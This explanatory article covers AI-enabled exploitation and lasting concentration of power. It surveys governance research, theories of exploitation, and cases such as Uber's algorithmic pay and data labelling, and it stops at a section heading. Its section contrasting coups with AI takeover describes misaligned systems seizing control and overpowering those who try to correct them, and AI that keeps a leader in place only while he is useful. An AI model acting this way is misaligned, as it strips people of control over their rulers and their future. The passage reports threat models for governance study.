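# AI-enabled exploitation and irreversible concentrations of power

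## The claim and its four parts

Researchers who study AI and the concentration of power ask whether artificial intelligence could let a few people or organisations gain lasting control over everyone else. Their work is part of AI governance, the study of how states, companies and laws should steer the technology, and it draws on older political science about how rulers keep and lose power. One version of the concern begins with exploitation. Some states and companies take unfair advantage of people they hold power over, and AI can let them do this with fewer resources and make it harder to detect. AI may also let such an institution do without the people it mistreats, until voters, courts and strikers could no longer remove it.

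An institution, for this purpose, is any state body or company able to make and enforce decisions over many people. Set out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Exploitation: some institutions use AI to take unfair advantage of people's vulnerability or lack of power, for the institution's own gain.
2. Dependence: AI reduces these institutions' need for the work, taxes, obedience or consent of people who could withhold them, a need that used to restrain them.
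3. Oversight: the public, acting directly or through elected bodies, courts and watchdogs, does not find out about the exploitation, or finds out and cannot stop it.
4. Irreversibility: nobody has an affordable way back from the position that results.

If all four premises hold of the same institution, it has escaped democratic control and nobody can remove it. Combining evidence from different institutions can easily produce a conclusion that is true of none of them, for example if the exploitation premise rests on a welfare agency, the oversight premise on an intelligence service and the irreversibility premise on an imagined world government.

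The four premises together are also less likely to be true than any one of them alone. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 24 percent (0.7⁴). Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because the four are connected. An institution that can run without its workers has less to fear from strikes, which are one way for the public to enforce its will and to recover from bad rule. Anyone convinced of the dependence premise should therefore find the last two more likely than they would seem on their own.

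The closest published argument to this one is in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Extreme concentration then has three components: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The four-premise argument has a lower bar in one respect, because it would cover an institution that permanently exploited a minority while most citizens did rather well out of the arrangement, whereas Stead and Hobbs's definition would not.

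The evidence for the premises is uneven, though exploitation and failed oversight can be studied in deployed systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems through their lifecycles, in political regimes ranging from the United States to China, and found features that enable authoritarianism in democracies and autocracies alike. Systems under central executive direction, especially in security and military bodies, often escaped formal oversight. Where many parties ran a system together, accountability was so diffuse that the system could become entrenched. These cases show that the pattern exists outside dictatorships, but six are too few to establish how common it is, and a feature that enables authoritarianism can exist without being used to exploit anyone.

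The dependence premise rests more on an argument about history. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation to function, and that competitive machine substitutes would remove that need. The second point is a prediction about what would happen as machines replace people, and that replacement is still incomplete. The claim of irreversibility rests only on reasoning about what future systems would make possible, because there are no cases to examine.

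### AI at the end of 2026

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from hand-written rules. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on large amounts of data. The models that matter most here are large language models, which read and produce text and computer code. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a company's databases or a payment system, that carries out the steps of an assigned task by itself. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer can no longer withdraw it. Running any model for millions of users still takes a lot of specialised hardware, which few firms own.

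Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The difference matters a lot for the dependence premise, because AI that met only the second definition could replace a ministry's clerks, but the ministry would still need police officers.

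Current systems fall short of the stricter definition, but they have improved very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the best models of early 2023 did little better than chance on a set of hard science questions, and that the best models two years later outscored people with doctoral training. A British government study cited in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 overview on the forum LessWrong, found that AI is now more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers. Agents carry out longer tasks than before with less supervision, but are still unreliable on complex ones.

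Forecasts of full automation vary with the wording of the question. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human *tasks* by 2047. When asked about all human *occupations*, they gave even odds by 2116. Several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years.

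### States, companies and alliances between them

Many institutions could satisfy the exploitation premise. An employer, a landlord with thousands of flats or a benefits office can all use AI to exploit people who have no alternative. Hardly any such institutions could become impossible to remove, because a government can fine, break up or abolish them. The full argument therefore concerns only national governments, the security and military bodies within them, and the companies that build or host the most capable AI.

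The companies have a strong position in the market. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA, the American chip designer, took 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had 88 percent of the usage among businesses that build on language models. However, market share does not give these firms rule over people, since none of them commands a police force and they compete with one another.

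*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates the likelihood of different routes and reaches a similar conclusion. It gives a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves heads of government. The most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the threat coming and has the means to stop it. Nonplus says these numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so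 the 23 percent deserves little weight. The reason for ranking governments above companies is stronger than the numbers, but it applies only when the government opposes the company.

### AI takeover and ordinary inequality

In the four-premise argument, the AI does not malfunction. It may do exactly what its operator wants, and the harm comes from the operator's goals. This differs from the best-known catastrophic scenario for AI, an AI takeover, in which the systems themselves seize control. The usual explanation for a takeover is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and is capable enough to overpower the people who try to correct it.

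*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares such coups with AI takeovers. Both begin with humanity developing superhuman AI. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself. In a coup, a small group controls the AI and uses it to seize power. Some remedies, such as auditing models for hidden objectives, help against both.

Technical success at alignment protects people against AI takeover but does not by itself protect them against their rulers. It could even make matters worse. As 80,000 Hours points out, a would-be autocrat who suspects that the AI might turn on him has a reason to hold back, and dependable AI would remove that reason.

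The boundary between human and AI rule is blurry in practice. In the online discussion of the coups report, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI almost completely, because most humans would oppose the plan and could not be relied on to supervise the AI. That trust would give misaligned systems an opening. The same discussion raised the case of a leader who believes he is in charge while the AI systems keep him in place only as long as he is useful. It is hard to say whether this is human or AI rule, and the difference may not matter much to the people being ruled. Kulveit and colleagues describe another possibility, in which nobody seizes power and humans gradually lose influence as machines take over one function after another. The mechanism is the one in the dependence premise, but it might end with no human institution in control.

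The argument is also distinct from concern about ordinary inequality, which is already severe. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, more than 800 million people live on under $3 a day while the world's three wealthiest men hold about $1 trillion between them, and nearly six billion people live without free and fair elections. The same profile also reports that income inequality between the world's people is falling, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than about a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. The feared outcome differs from the present one less in the size of the gap than in whether worse-off people can still do anything about it. Poor people can now vote, where there are elections, and can refuse to work or fight, but the argument is about a world where nobody would lose anything if they refused.

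Such a world might look quite normal. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described an America in which people grow richer and keep voting for whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what the public believes. No coup takes place, and counting elections would not reveal the change.

### Where the idea came from

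The starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and he saw advantages in a good one, which could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent states cannot.

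Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton has shaped much of the later discussion. When a single state goes wrong today, rivals overtake it or intervene, its people emigrate, foreign technology spreads into it, and happier societies nearby give reformers a model. A singleton would have no outside societies to limit the damage in these ways. With good enough surveillance and security technology, Bostrom wrote, it "might be perpetually stable".

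That remark was a conjecture without much of a mechanism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman provided one in 2022 in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on how the future could settle into a narrow range of outcomes. Earlier regimes decayed partly because they had to work through people, who die, change their minds and want things for themselves. AGI could store a regime's values without error and staff its institutions with systems that kept to them. This could last for millions of years if the regime's central institution also held uncontested economic and military dominance. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be feasible. It says little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution, and allows that almost nobody might.

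From 2025 the literature turned to nearer and more political questions about who might gain such power, how they might do it, and who could stop them. Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, and the coups report and the first version of Hadshar's profile followed in April. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed "human takeover" beside AI takeover among the great challenges of a period of very rapid progress. The 2026 work has mostly been about definitions, maps of the field and rough probabilities.

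The LessWrong overview counts perhaps a dozen people working on the problem full-time, and many of them have worked on each other's texts. Finnveden co-wrote both the lock-in report and the coups report. Hadshar co-wrote the coups report and the 80,000 Hours profile, and commented on Stead and Hobbs's draft. One research group, Forethought, published or hosts several of these texts. Agreement among these people is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

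### Why concentration is not enough

The most useful sceptical reply comes from outside that circle, in Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They examine the ways AI might lead to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment, and what would have to fail for each to happen. They accept that surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decisions can expand the influence of whoever controls the systems. But they write that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment. Anyone who asserts either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

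Sienicki and Sienicki's model of gradual disempowerment has three steps. Authority passes to AI-mediated systems, people lose meaningful agency, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own argument. For example, a government that delegates decisions to AI has taken the first step but not the last if it keeps the right to overrule the AI, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki also don't treat dispersing powerful capabilities as the safe alternative, since capabilities held by many actors are hard to monitor.

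There are also positive reasons to think correction might work. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power could stay distributed by default. AI may prove less powerful than expected, or no developer may keep a long lead. Existing regulation may be enough to spread the gains. Electorates, the press and most of today's powerful people stand to lose from extreme concentration, so they have good reason to resist it if they can tell what is happening.

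Those who take the worry seriously have a partial answer, because they name the correctives they expect to fail. Stead and Hobbs list four: the ruling coalition, which can desert a leader; the population, whose labour and cooperation he needs; rival states and companies, which can overtake him; and his own death. They describe how AI might weaken each one. Several of the mechanisms they describe depend on AI that does not yet exist, and the sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that any of them would be fully effective against an opposition that also has AI.

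The demand is hardest to meet for the fourth premise, irreversibility. Sienicki and Sienicki note, in discussing infrastructure failures, that a society's failure to recover within some period of observation is poor evidence that it never will. Similarly, a regime's long survival cannot establish that it is irreversible, because a regime that has lasted forty years may fall in the forty-first, as several have. Establishing the premise requires an account of which ways of reversing the regime's hold on power have closed, and what keeps them closed.

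## What makes a use of AI exploitative

Philosophers disagree about what exploitation is, so researchers cannot settle whether a company exploits anyone just by measuring what it pays, charges and keeps. Some definitions make almost every employer an exploiter, while others exclude almost every deal that both sides have agreed to. The exploitation premise requires a definition between these extremes.

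Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, surveys the competing theories and begins with a definition they can all share: A exploits B when A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. A must actually benefit, so someone who offers to save a drowning child for a million dollars and then withdraws the offer has behaved exploitatively but has not exploited anyone. "Taking advantage" is the difficult part of the definition, because a chess player can take advantage of an opponent's mistake without wronging anyone.

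In the standard test case for exploitation, A finds B at the bottom of a pit and could easily pull B out, but will do so only if B pays a million euros or signs a contract to work in A's sweatshop. B signs the contract. Nearly everyone thinks A exploits B, even though B agreed to the terms and is better off than in the pit. A theory of exploitation has to explain what A did wrong.

### Harm, unpaid labour and force

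Exploitation doesn't seem to require harm, in the sense of leaving someone worse off than they would have been without the exploiter. Vrousalis gives an example in which A and B live on common land and produce 5 units of goods each. A fences off the land and hires B, who now does all the work, and output rises so much that A ends up with 100 units and B with 6. An equal split would have given each 53. The contract seems exploitative even though both have more than they did before. Harm isn't sufficient for exploitation either, since a robber gains by harming his victim, and robbery is a different wrong. One could instead measure harm against the equal split, but that would require a separate reason to think B had a claim to half.

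Marx measured exploitation by comparing the labour people give with the labour they get back. If a worker whose wages are worth six hours of labour works for twelve, six hours go unpaid, and Marx put the rate of exploitation at 100 percent (six unpaid hours divided by six paid ones). Social scientists like such definitions because they yield a number. But gifts are also unequal exchanges, and so is taxpayers' support for people too ill to work.

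Many Marxists add that the worker must have no acceptable alternative to doing the unpaid labour. This excludes gifts but not taxes, which the state forces people to pay, so disabled people on benefits would still count as exploiters. The economist John Roemer also describes a case without force. Two landowners live comfortably without working. One has much better land and offers the other a job on it. The wage is slightly more than the other already lives on, and the owner keeps the rest of a far larger harvest. The neighbour could refuse and still live well, but Roemer thinks the arrangement is exploitative, though the intuition is weaker here than in the pit case.

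### Unfair prices, unfair shares and disrespect

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that A exploits B when A charges an unfair price, and that a fair price is roughly what the good would fetch in a perfectly competitive market. A rope costs five dollars, and B would pay about that much if several sellers were competing at the pit, so on this account A's demand for a million is exploitative.

A regulator could try to apply this test. Vrousalis objects that a very poor seller who overcharges a very rich customer does not seem to exploit him. His other objection is more important for AI. Suppose women greatly outnumber men in some society, and women work long hours raising babies for low pay while men earn high salaries for very little work. Every market clears and nobody blocks competition, so these wages pass Wertheimer's test. Similarly, on an app with far more workers than jobs, the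 going rate could be perfectly competitive and still very low.

Roemer judged exploitation by the distribution of property rather than by prices. On his view, one group exploits another if the second would be better off, and the first worse off, if the second left with an equal share of society's transferable assets, such as land and machinery. Vrousalis replies that people condemn the offer at the pit without asking who owned what beforehand. He also describes an ant who works all summer and then sells food at an extortionate price to a grasshopper who did not work. Even after the sale, the ant has less than it deserves compared with the grasshopper, so the grasshopper can't complain about the distribution. Vrousalis thinks the ant is still preying on the weak. Readers who feel that the grasshopper brought this on itself may disagree.

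An exchange can also seem wrong because it is disrespectful. In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser describes a thirsty hiker lost in the desert who buys a bottle of water from another traveller for $1,000. The water saves the hiker's life, so he benefits far more than the seller, and the division of the gains can't be the problem. Allen Wood, whom Susser follows here, holds that it is degrading to have other people treat your weaknesses as their opportunities. Susser counts either unfairness or degradation as enough to make an exchange exploitative. He also separates an unfair process, in which one side hides or manipulates the terms, from unfair terms, which can result from an honest process.

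### Vulnerability and domination

Other theories start from the relationship between the two people. On the simplest of these, A exploits B by using B's vulnerability for gain. This covers the pit and desert cases, but it also covers a surgeon who earns a good income by operating on diseased livers.

Vrousalis favours a narrower condition, that A must gain by *dominating* B. In its general sense, domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. Vrousalis focuses on the reasons the weaker person ends up acting on. A good surgeon has power over her patients but helps them act for the sake of their health, which they would want whether or not she had that power, whereas a bully gets people to do things because he has power over them. On this view, exploitation is the "dividend" that the powerful draw from the servitude of others.

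Vrousalis defends this theory in his own work, which may explain why it fares better than its rivals in his survey. It fits long relationships, such as employment, better than brief ones. The hiker deals with the water seller for only five minutes, so calling him the seller's servant is an exaggeration, although he is certainly at the seller's mercy.

None of these theories handles every case, but assessing institutions doesn't require one that does. The unfairness that the exploitation premise requires may lie in the terms, the process or the use of power itself. Showing exploitation requires identifying the gain, the vulnerability and the unfairness separately, and evidence of large profits establishes only the gain.

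### One transaction or the whole arrangement

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) ask whether a company that takes very little from each of a billion people can be exploiting them. They examine the use of AI to analyse people's data and then target them with advertisements, search results or recommendations that shape their behaviour. They define exploitation as intentionally using an imbalance of knowledge, power or resources to get someone to agree to terms they would never accept on a more equal footing.

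Benn and Lazar distinguish interactional criticisms from structural ones. An interactional criticism concerns what one party does to another, and the injured person has a complaint of her own. A structural criticism concerns the arrangement that results from millions of such dealings, including how it distributes power, knowledge and resources. No individual has a right to a particular distribution, so people have to decide together which one they want.

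The interactional complaint is weak when applied to free online services, because one user's data is worth almost nothing. Benn and Lazar compare the company to an art collector. Buying a masterpiece cheaply from an owner who has no idea of its value would be exploitation, but one user's data is more like a single piece of a valuable jigsaw puzzle. Many copies of every piece are in circulation, and the collector has to spend heavily to put the puzzle together. Free email and search seem a reasonable exchange for one piece.

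As a group, however, the users supply something the company cannot do without. If they could bargain together, they would surely ask for a larger share of the money and some control over what the company does with its predictions. But they can't, and a single refusal achieves little. Benn and Lazar cite work suggesting that a model can learn to infer sensitive facts about everyone from data on as few as a fifth of the population. Once that fifth has agreed to share their data, anyone who refuses loses the benefits of sharing and gains almost no privacy.

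This argument could imply that any supermarket chain exploits its customers, since they too would get better terms if they all bargained together. Benn and Lazar partly answer this objection when they discuss employment. Google is much more powerful than an engineer it wants to hire, but if she has other good offers, the imbalance does not affect the deal. A structural charge of exploitation therefore depends on how easily people could go elsewhere, which varies greatly across the main cases in which critics accuse companies of using AI to exploit people.

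### Pay-setting at Uber

Susser thinks that when digital platforms exploit people who work through an app, this is mostly an old wrong done with new tools, because people have worried about employers exploiting workers for as long as there have been employers. The best measured example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, which sets both the passenger's price and the driver's pay.

Uber's British fares used to depend on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25 percent. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing" in London. An algorithm now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers' weekly statements stopped listing what passengers had paid, and Uber forbids drivers from asking.

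Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got round this by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds on them. They obtained the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, through Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group for app workers. Drivers helped to choose what to measure. Binns and colleagues then compared the periods before and after the change:

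| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting time, in real terms | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting time, in real terms | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's takings per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures do not deduct fuel, insurance or repairs. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Waiting time had also grown, and in most months since 2023 drivers spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

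Uber's hourly takings rose by 38 percent even though its mean share per trip stayed at 25 percent. Binns and colleagues attribute this to Uber now taking a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose a driver makes two trips, one for £10 of which Uber keeps nothing, and one for £50 of which it keeps half. Uber's average share per trip is 25 percent, but it has kept £25 of the £60 total, or about 42 percent. On some real trips, the driver's pay exceeds the fare and Uber makes a loss.

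A few of the results are less certain than the rest. Binns and colleagues mention no adjustment for inflation where they report the 38 percent rise, and British prices rose a lot between the two periods, so some of the increase may be inflation. They also claim that pay became much harder to predict. A statistical model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, with a score of 0.84 where 1 is perfect, but a model trained on 2022 trips scored minus 54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. Strangely, a model trained on 2017 trips still scored 0.79 on 2023. Models trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

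The drivers were volunteers, recruited from the country's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers by a group that campaigns against Uber. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and the drivers in their workshop blamed a recruitment drive. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, an Uber spokesperson said that the company did not recognise the figures and that its weekly average share had been stable for years.

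Critics also charge that Uber offers each driver the least that driver will accept. Veena Dubal, a legal scholar, calls this algorithmic wage discrimination. As she explained in Marketplace's *how ride hail companies use data to pay drivers less* (2023), two people can do the same work at the same time and earn very different amounts because of what the firm has learned about each of them. Worker Info Exchange made a similar allegation in a claim filed in Amsterdam in September 2026, concerning about 241,000 drivers. Uber denies it, saying that it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use a history of refusals to personalise pay, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had earlier spoken of "targeting of different trips to different drivers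 based on their preferences", which might mean only that the app chooses which trips to show to each driver.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether ride-hailing apps base pay offers on what each driver will put up with. Gardner, in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*, an investigation for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, found that Uber and Lyft offered drivers different amounts for the same rides, but this doesn't establish that the apps tailored the offers to each driver. A driver who often turns down work presumably needs a better offer, so Kala (2025) reasons that if pay were personalised, the effect on earnings should vary with drivers' past refusals. In the Oxford data, the drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more offers, whereas one would expect them to accept fewer if the algorithm offered more to reluctant drivers. But the difference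 was small, and drivers who accept more jobs spend less time waiting, which raises their hourly pay anyway.

Exploitation does not require personalised pay, though. Uber gains from each trip, and many drivers depend on the income. Drivers wait at their own expense, so extra drivers cost the company almost nothing and make all of them more anxious to take the next job. The algorithm replaces a pay rule that any driver could check with millions of separate prices that are impossible for drivers to check. Susser would call that process unfair whatever the level of pay. It is harder to say whether the terms are also unfair. On Wertheimer's test, they may not be if so many people want to drive that competition alone would produce the same low rate.

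The domination theory applies most clearly. One driver in the workshop said that he turned down two jobs, heard nothing more from the app, and wondered whether he was being punished. He felt he had better accept the next job whether it suited him or not. Nobody outside Uber knows whether the app penalises refusals, but Uber could make it do so at any time, the driver couldn't tell, and he already behaves as if it does.

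### Personalised prices

Sellers can do to customers what Dubal accuses Uber of doing to drivers. Each buyer has a reservation price, the most they would pay for something. A seller with enough data on a person's income, habits and past purchases can try to estimate that price and charge just below it. Economists call this first-degree price discrimination. In the traditional view, it is bad for consumers because the seller captures all the gains from the sale, but good for efficiency because anyone willing to pay more than the cost of production gets to buy.

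Some personalised prices are fair. A drug company that charges less in poor countries than in rich ones lets people buy medicine they could not afford at a uniform price. Jeffrey Moriarty, an ethicist whom Susser discusses, holds that even highly personalised prices are not exploitative if buyers know about them and can shop elsewhere.

The law professor Oren Bar-Gill found that the traditional view overlooks the fact that people misjudge what things are worth to them. Suppose a gym membership costs £30 to provide. A customer who will hardly ever go would get £20 of benefit from it, but in January he imagines he would get £50, and an algorithm offers it to him at £49. He loses £29 and the gym gains £19, so together they are £10 worse off than if he hadn't joined. An algorithm may also be able to find the people most likely to make this mistake, or encourage people to make it. This customer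 is vulnerable because he misjudges himself and doesn't know what other people are paying, not because he is poor or desperate.

Susser sees this as new. People do not usually worry about exploitation when they buy and sell, if only because shopkeepers could not tell which customers would pay more. Data collection helps sellers tell, and it is no longer confined to websites. Retailers have tried out cameras that recognise customers and electronic price tags that change to suit them.

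Still, this case is weaker than Uber's. Susser relies on Bar-Gill's theory and some trials, which show what sellers could do, whereas Binns and colleagues have trip records. A buyer can also usually refuse a pair of shoes, or find them elsewhere, more easily than a driver can give up an income. Personalised prices for rent, insurance or medicine would be much more worrying, because people can't do without these things for long.

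### Labelling data and moderating content

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have sorted and labelled by hand. Similar workers review violent or sexual material so that platforms can remove it. Firms often split this work into very small tasks and use websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to send them to people at home or in computer centres, many of whom are in poor countries.

In May 2024 a group of tech workers in Kenya wrote an open letter asking US President Joe Biden to stop big technology companies from exploiting African workers. Susser quotes from it at length. The workers described watching murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day and without adequate mental health care, and wrote that many of them earned less than $2 an hour. The letter is testimony from people campaigning for better treatment and does not give an average wage,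 but giving someone that job and no proper care afterwards is wrong whatever the average wage is.

The technology companies gain cheap labelled data and cleaner platforms. The workers are vulnerable because they have few better jobs available and a firm can send the same tasks to another country. On Wertheimer's account, the workers might have no complaint, since $2 an hour could well be a competitive wage where jobs are scarce. The respect theories explain much better what is objectionable about leaving people to cope alone with what they have seen. On Roemer's theory, the relevant fact would be that the companies own the computers and the models while the workers own almost nothing.

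Here, unlike at Uber, AI is the product of the exploited work. Sometimes it also assigns that work. The exploitation is the same kind found in sweatshops, but the platforms let a small staff in California hire people on several continents without setting up a factory on any of them.

Data labelling is also the case most relevant to irreversible concentrations of power. The buyers of labelled data include companies that build AI models, which are among the few institutions that might one day become very hard to remove. By contrast, governments have fined and banned Uber, and a shop that overcharges can lose its customers. For now, AI companies depend on the labellers to some extent because, as the sociologist Erik Olin Wright pointed out, an exploiter needs the people he exploits.

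### Manipulation, discrimination and surveillance

People often confuse exploitation with three other wrongs, and the same system may involve all four. Manipulation, as Benn and Lazar describe it, undermines someone's ability to choose well among the available options, for example by playing on a momentary whim or a known bias. The man in the pit signs because he understands his position perfectly, so he is not manipulated. An app that used psychological tricks to get people to stop smoking would manipulate them without exploiting them, if its makers gained nothing. The gym membership involves both wrongs if the algorithm encouraged the customer's mistake and the gym profited from it.

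Discrimination involves unequal treatment. A hiring program that rejects qualified women discriminates against them, even though the employer gains nothing and may well lose good staff. A company that cut all its workers' wages by the same unfair amount would exploit them without discriminating between them. Dubal's phrase "wage discrimination" can mislead here, because she means different pay for different individuals, which need not depend on race or sex.

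Surveillance can be wrong even if nobody acts on what it reveals. Benn and Lazar mention "God View", an internal Uber display showing the location of everyone using the service, which the company's founder liked to turn on as a party trick. They argue that being observable in this way makes people less free and less equal, even if the observer never does anything to them. Surveillance also makes exploitation easier by revealing who is desperate. A state can combine the two, as China has in Xinjiang with mass monitoring and forced labour.

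The differences affect what would count as a remedy. If Uber deleted all its data on individual drivers, it could still lower everyone's pay. Equal pay for the same trip would end wage discrimination in Dubal's sense, but that pay might still be too low.

### The defence from consent and mutual gain

The companies can reply that nobody forces people to drive for Uber or label images. People do this work because it is better than their other options, and a critic who calls it exploitation seems to claim to know their interests better than they do. The philosopher Chris Meyers points out that a sweatshop owner did not create the workers' poverty and has only added to their choices.

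The case of the man in the pit shows that agreement and mutual benefit are not enough to make a deal acceptable. According to Susser, this is because someone with no decent alternative will accept unfair or degrading terms, and the other party does wrong by using this to impose them. Consent still matters, because without it A would be a kidnapper. But Benn and Lazar assume, as many philosophers do, that if someone consents because they have no reasonable alternative, their consent does not make it permissible to treat them badly.

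The comparison with the pit is not quite fair to the companies. It is terrible to walk past a trapped man and do nothing, so A already owed B a rescue. But no company owes Nairobi a labelling office, and nobody would have accused a company of anything if it had never come. It seems strange that it could do wrong by offering people a job they prefer to what they had. Those who call the job exploitative have to hold that a company takes on new duties towards people when it enters into a relationship with them. Employment law rests on the same assumption, so it is not an unusual one, but the pit example does not prove it.

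Uber also has defences other than its drivers' consent. Drivers see the pay and the destination before they accept a trip. The company argues that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for trips that drivers don't want, and the Oxford records include some trips on which the driver received more than the passenger paid. Some drivers ended up better off. Uber told the BBC that British drivers earned over £1 billion through the app in a single quarter. Thousands continue to choose the work. Susser accepts that some of them drive only for extra cash and could stop at any time, so the charge of exploitation may be unwarranted in their case. Free online services have an even stronger defence. They serve people who could not afford a subscription, and turning the data into something useful takes a lot of money and ingenuity.

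Susser asks whether the company could provide the same benefits on better terms but refuses to. Uber could clearly give drivers more information. Lyft, its American rival, introduced a scheme that showed drivers what the passenger had paid for each ride, what went on external fees and what the company kept. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) describes how Lyft also guaranteed drivers at least 70 percent of each week's passenger payments after those fees. That guarantee is not obviously more generous than what Uber's drivers get, but Lyft's disclosures leave Uber no practical excuse for withholding the same information. The evidence on pay is less conclusive. Uber's takings per hour have risen, but the Oxford figure leaves out its spending on staff, offices and software, so it doesn't show how much more the company could afford to pay.

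Susser also thinks Uber helped create the lack of alternatives it profits from, by spending investors' money on fares so low that competitors went out of business. If he is right, Uber can't use Meyers's defence, because it did more than give drivers an extra option.

A government shouldn't necessarily ban work just because it is exploitative. Someone who labels images for $2 an hour presumably looked for something better first, and a ban would force her to search again. Susser borrows Wood's distinction between restraining exploiters and strengthening the people they could exploit. Fair labour standards, including newer laws on platform work, restrain the company. A basic income or another decent employer in town would allow a driver or labeller to turn the offer down.

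## Why institutions need the people they exploit, and how AI changes that

How far an institution can exploit people depends on how much each needs the other. Uber's drivers, for example, would get better terms if the company could not manage without them and they could agree to strike. The dependence premise is about the institution's need for people, which AI might reduce to very little.

### Power asymmetry and domination

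A power asymmetry exists when one party can impose burdens or terms on another, who can neither refuse them nor impose similar ones in return. For example, a tax office can freeze a shopkeeper's bank account, but she can't do anything similar to the office or decline to deal with it. If the law specifies when the office may freeze an account, and a court will hear her appeal, most people would not object to the asymmetry itself.

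Domination is more objectionable. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke, 2019) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which a dominator must be able to interfere in another person's choices "on an arbitrary basis". In the shopkeeper's case, the law and the court are there to prevent that. A slave owner who is kind, or just lazy, still dominates the people he owns, because nothing would stop him if he decided to interfere.

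This definition may cover too much. Any crowd could overpower a passer-by if everyone in it chose to, so the definition might imply that everyone is always dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a reply by Frank Lovett, who counts a group as dominating someone only if its members have solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. A class of students could in theory chase their professor out of the room, but no student has reason to expect the others to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet is in a worse position, because each diner can count on the other diners and staff to help throw him out.

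Coordination matters just as much for resisting domination. Citizens can check a government without belonging to any organisation, as long as enough of them expect others to protest too.

Pettit and Lovett deny that the powerful can reduce domination by restraining themselves, since they could stop whenever they liked. The restraint has to come from outside. Dependence is one such restraint. An employer who would lose his workforce by mistreating it has a reason to behave well even if he is not a good man. But this protects workers better as a group than individually, because he may need a hundred drivers and not care which hundred. He can also look for ways to stop needing them.

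### Strikes, refusals and taxes

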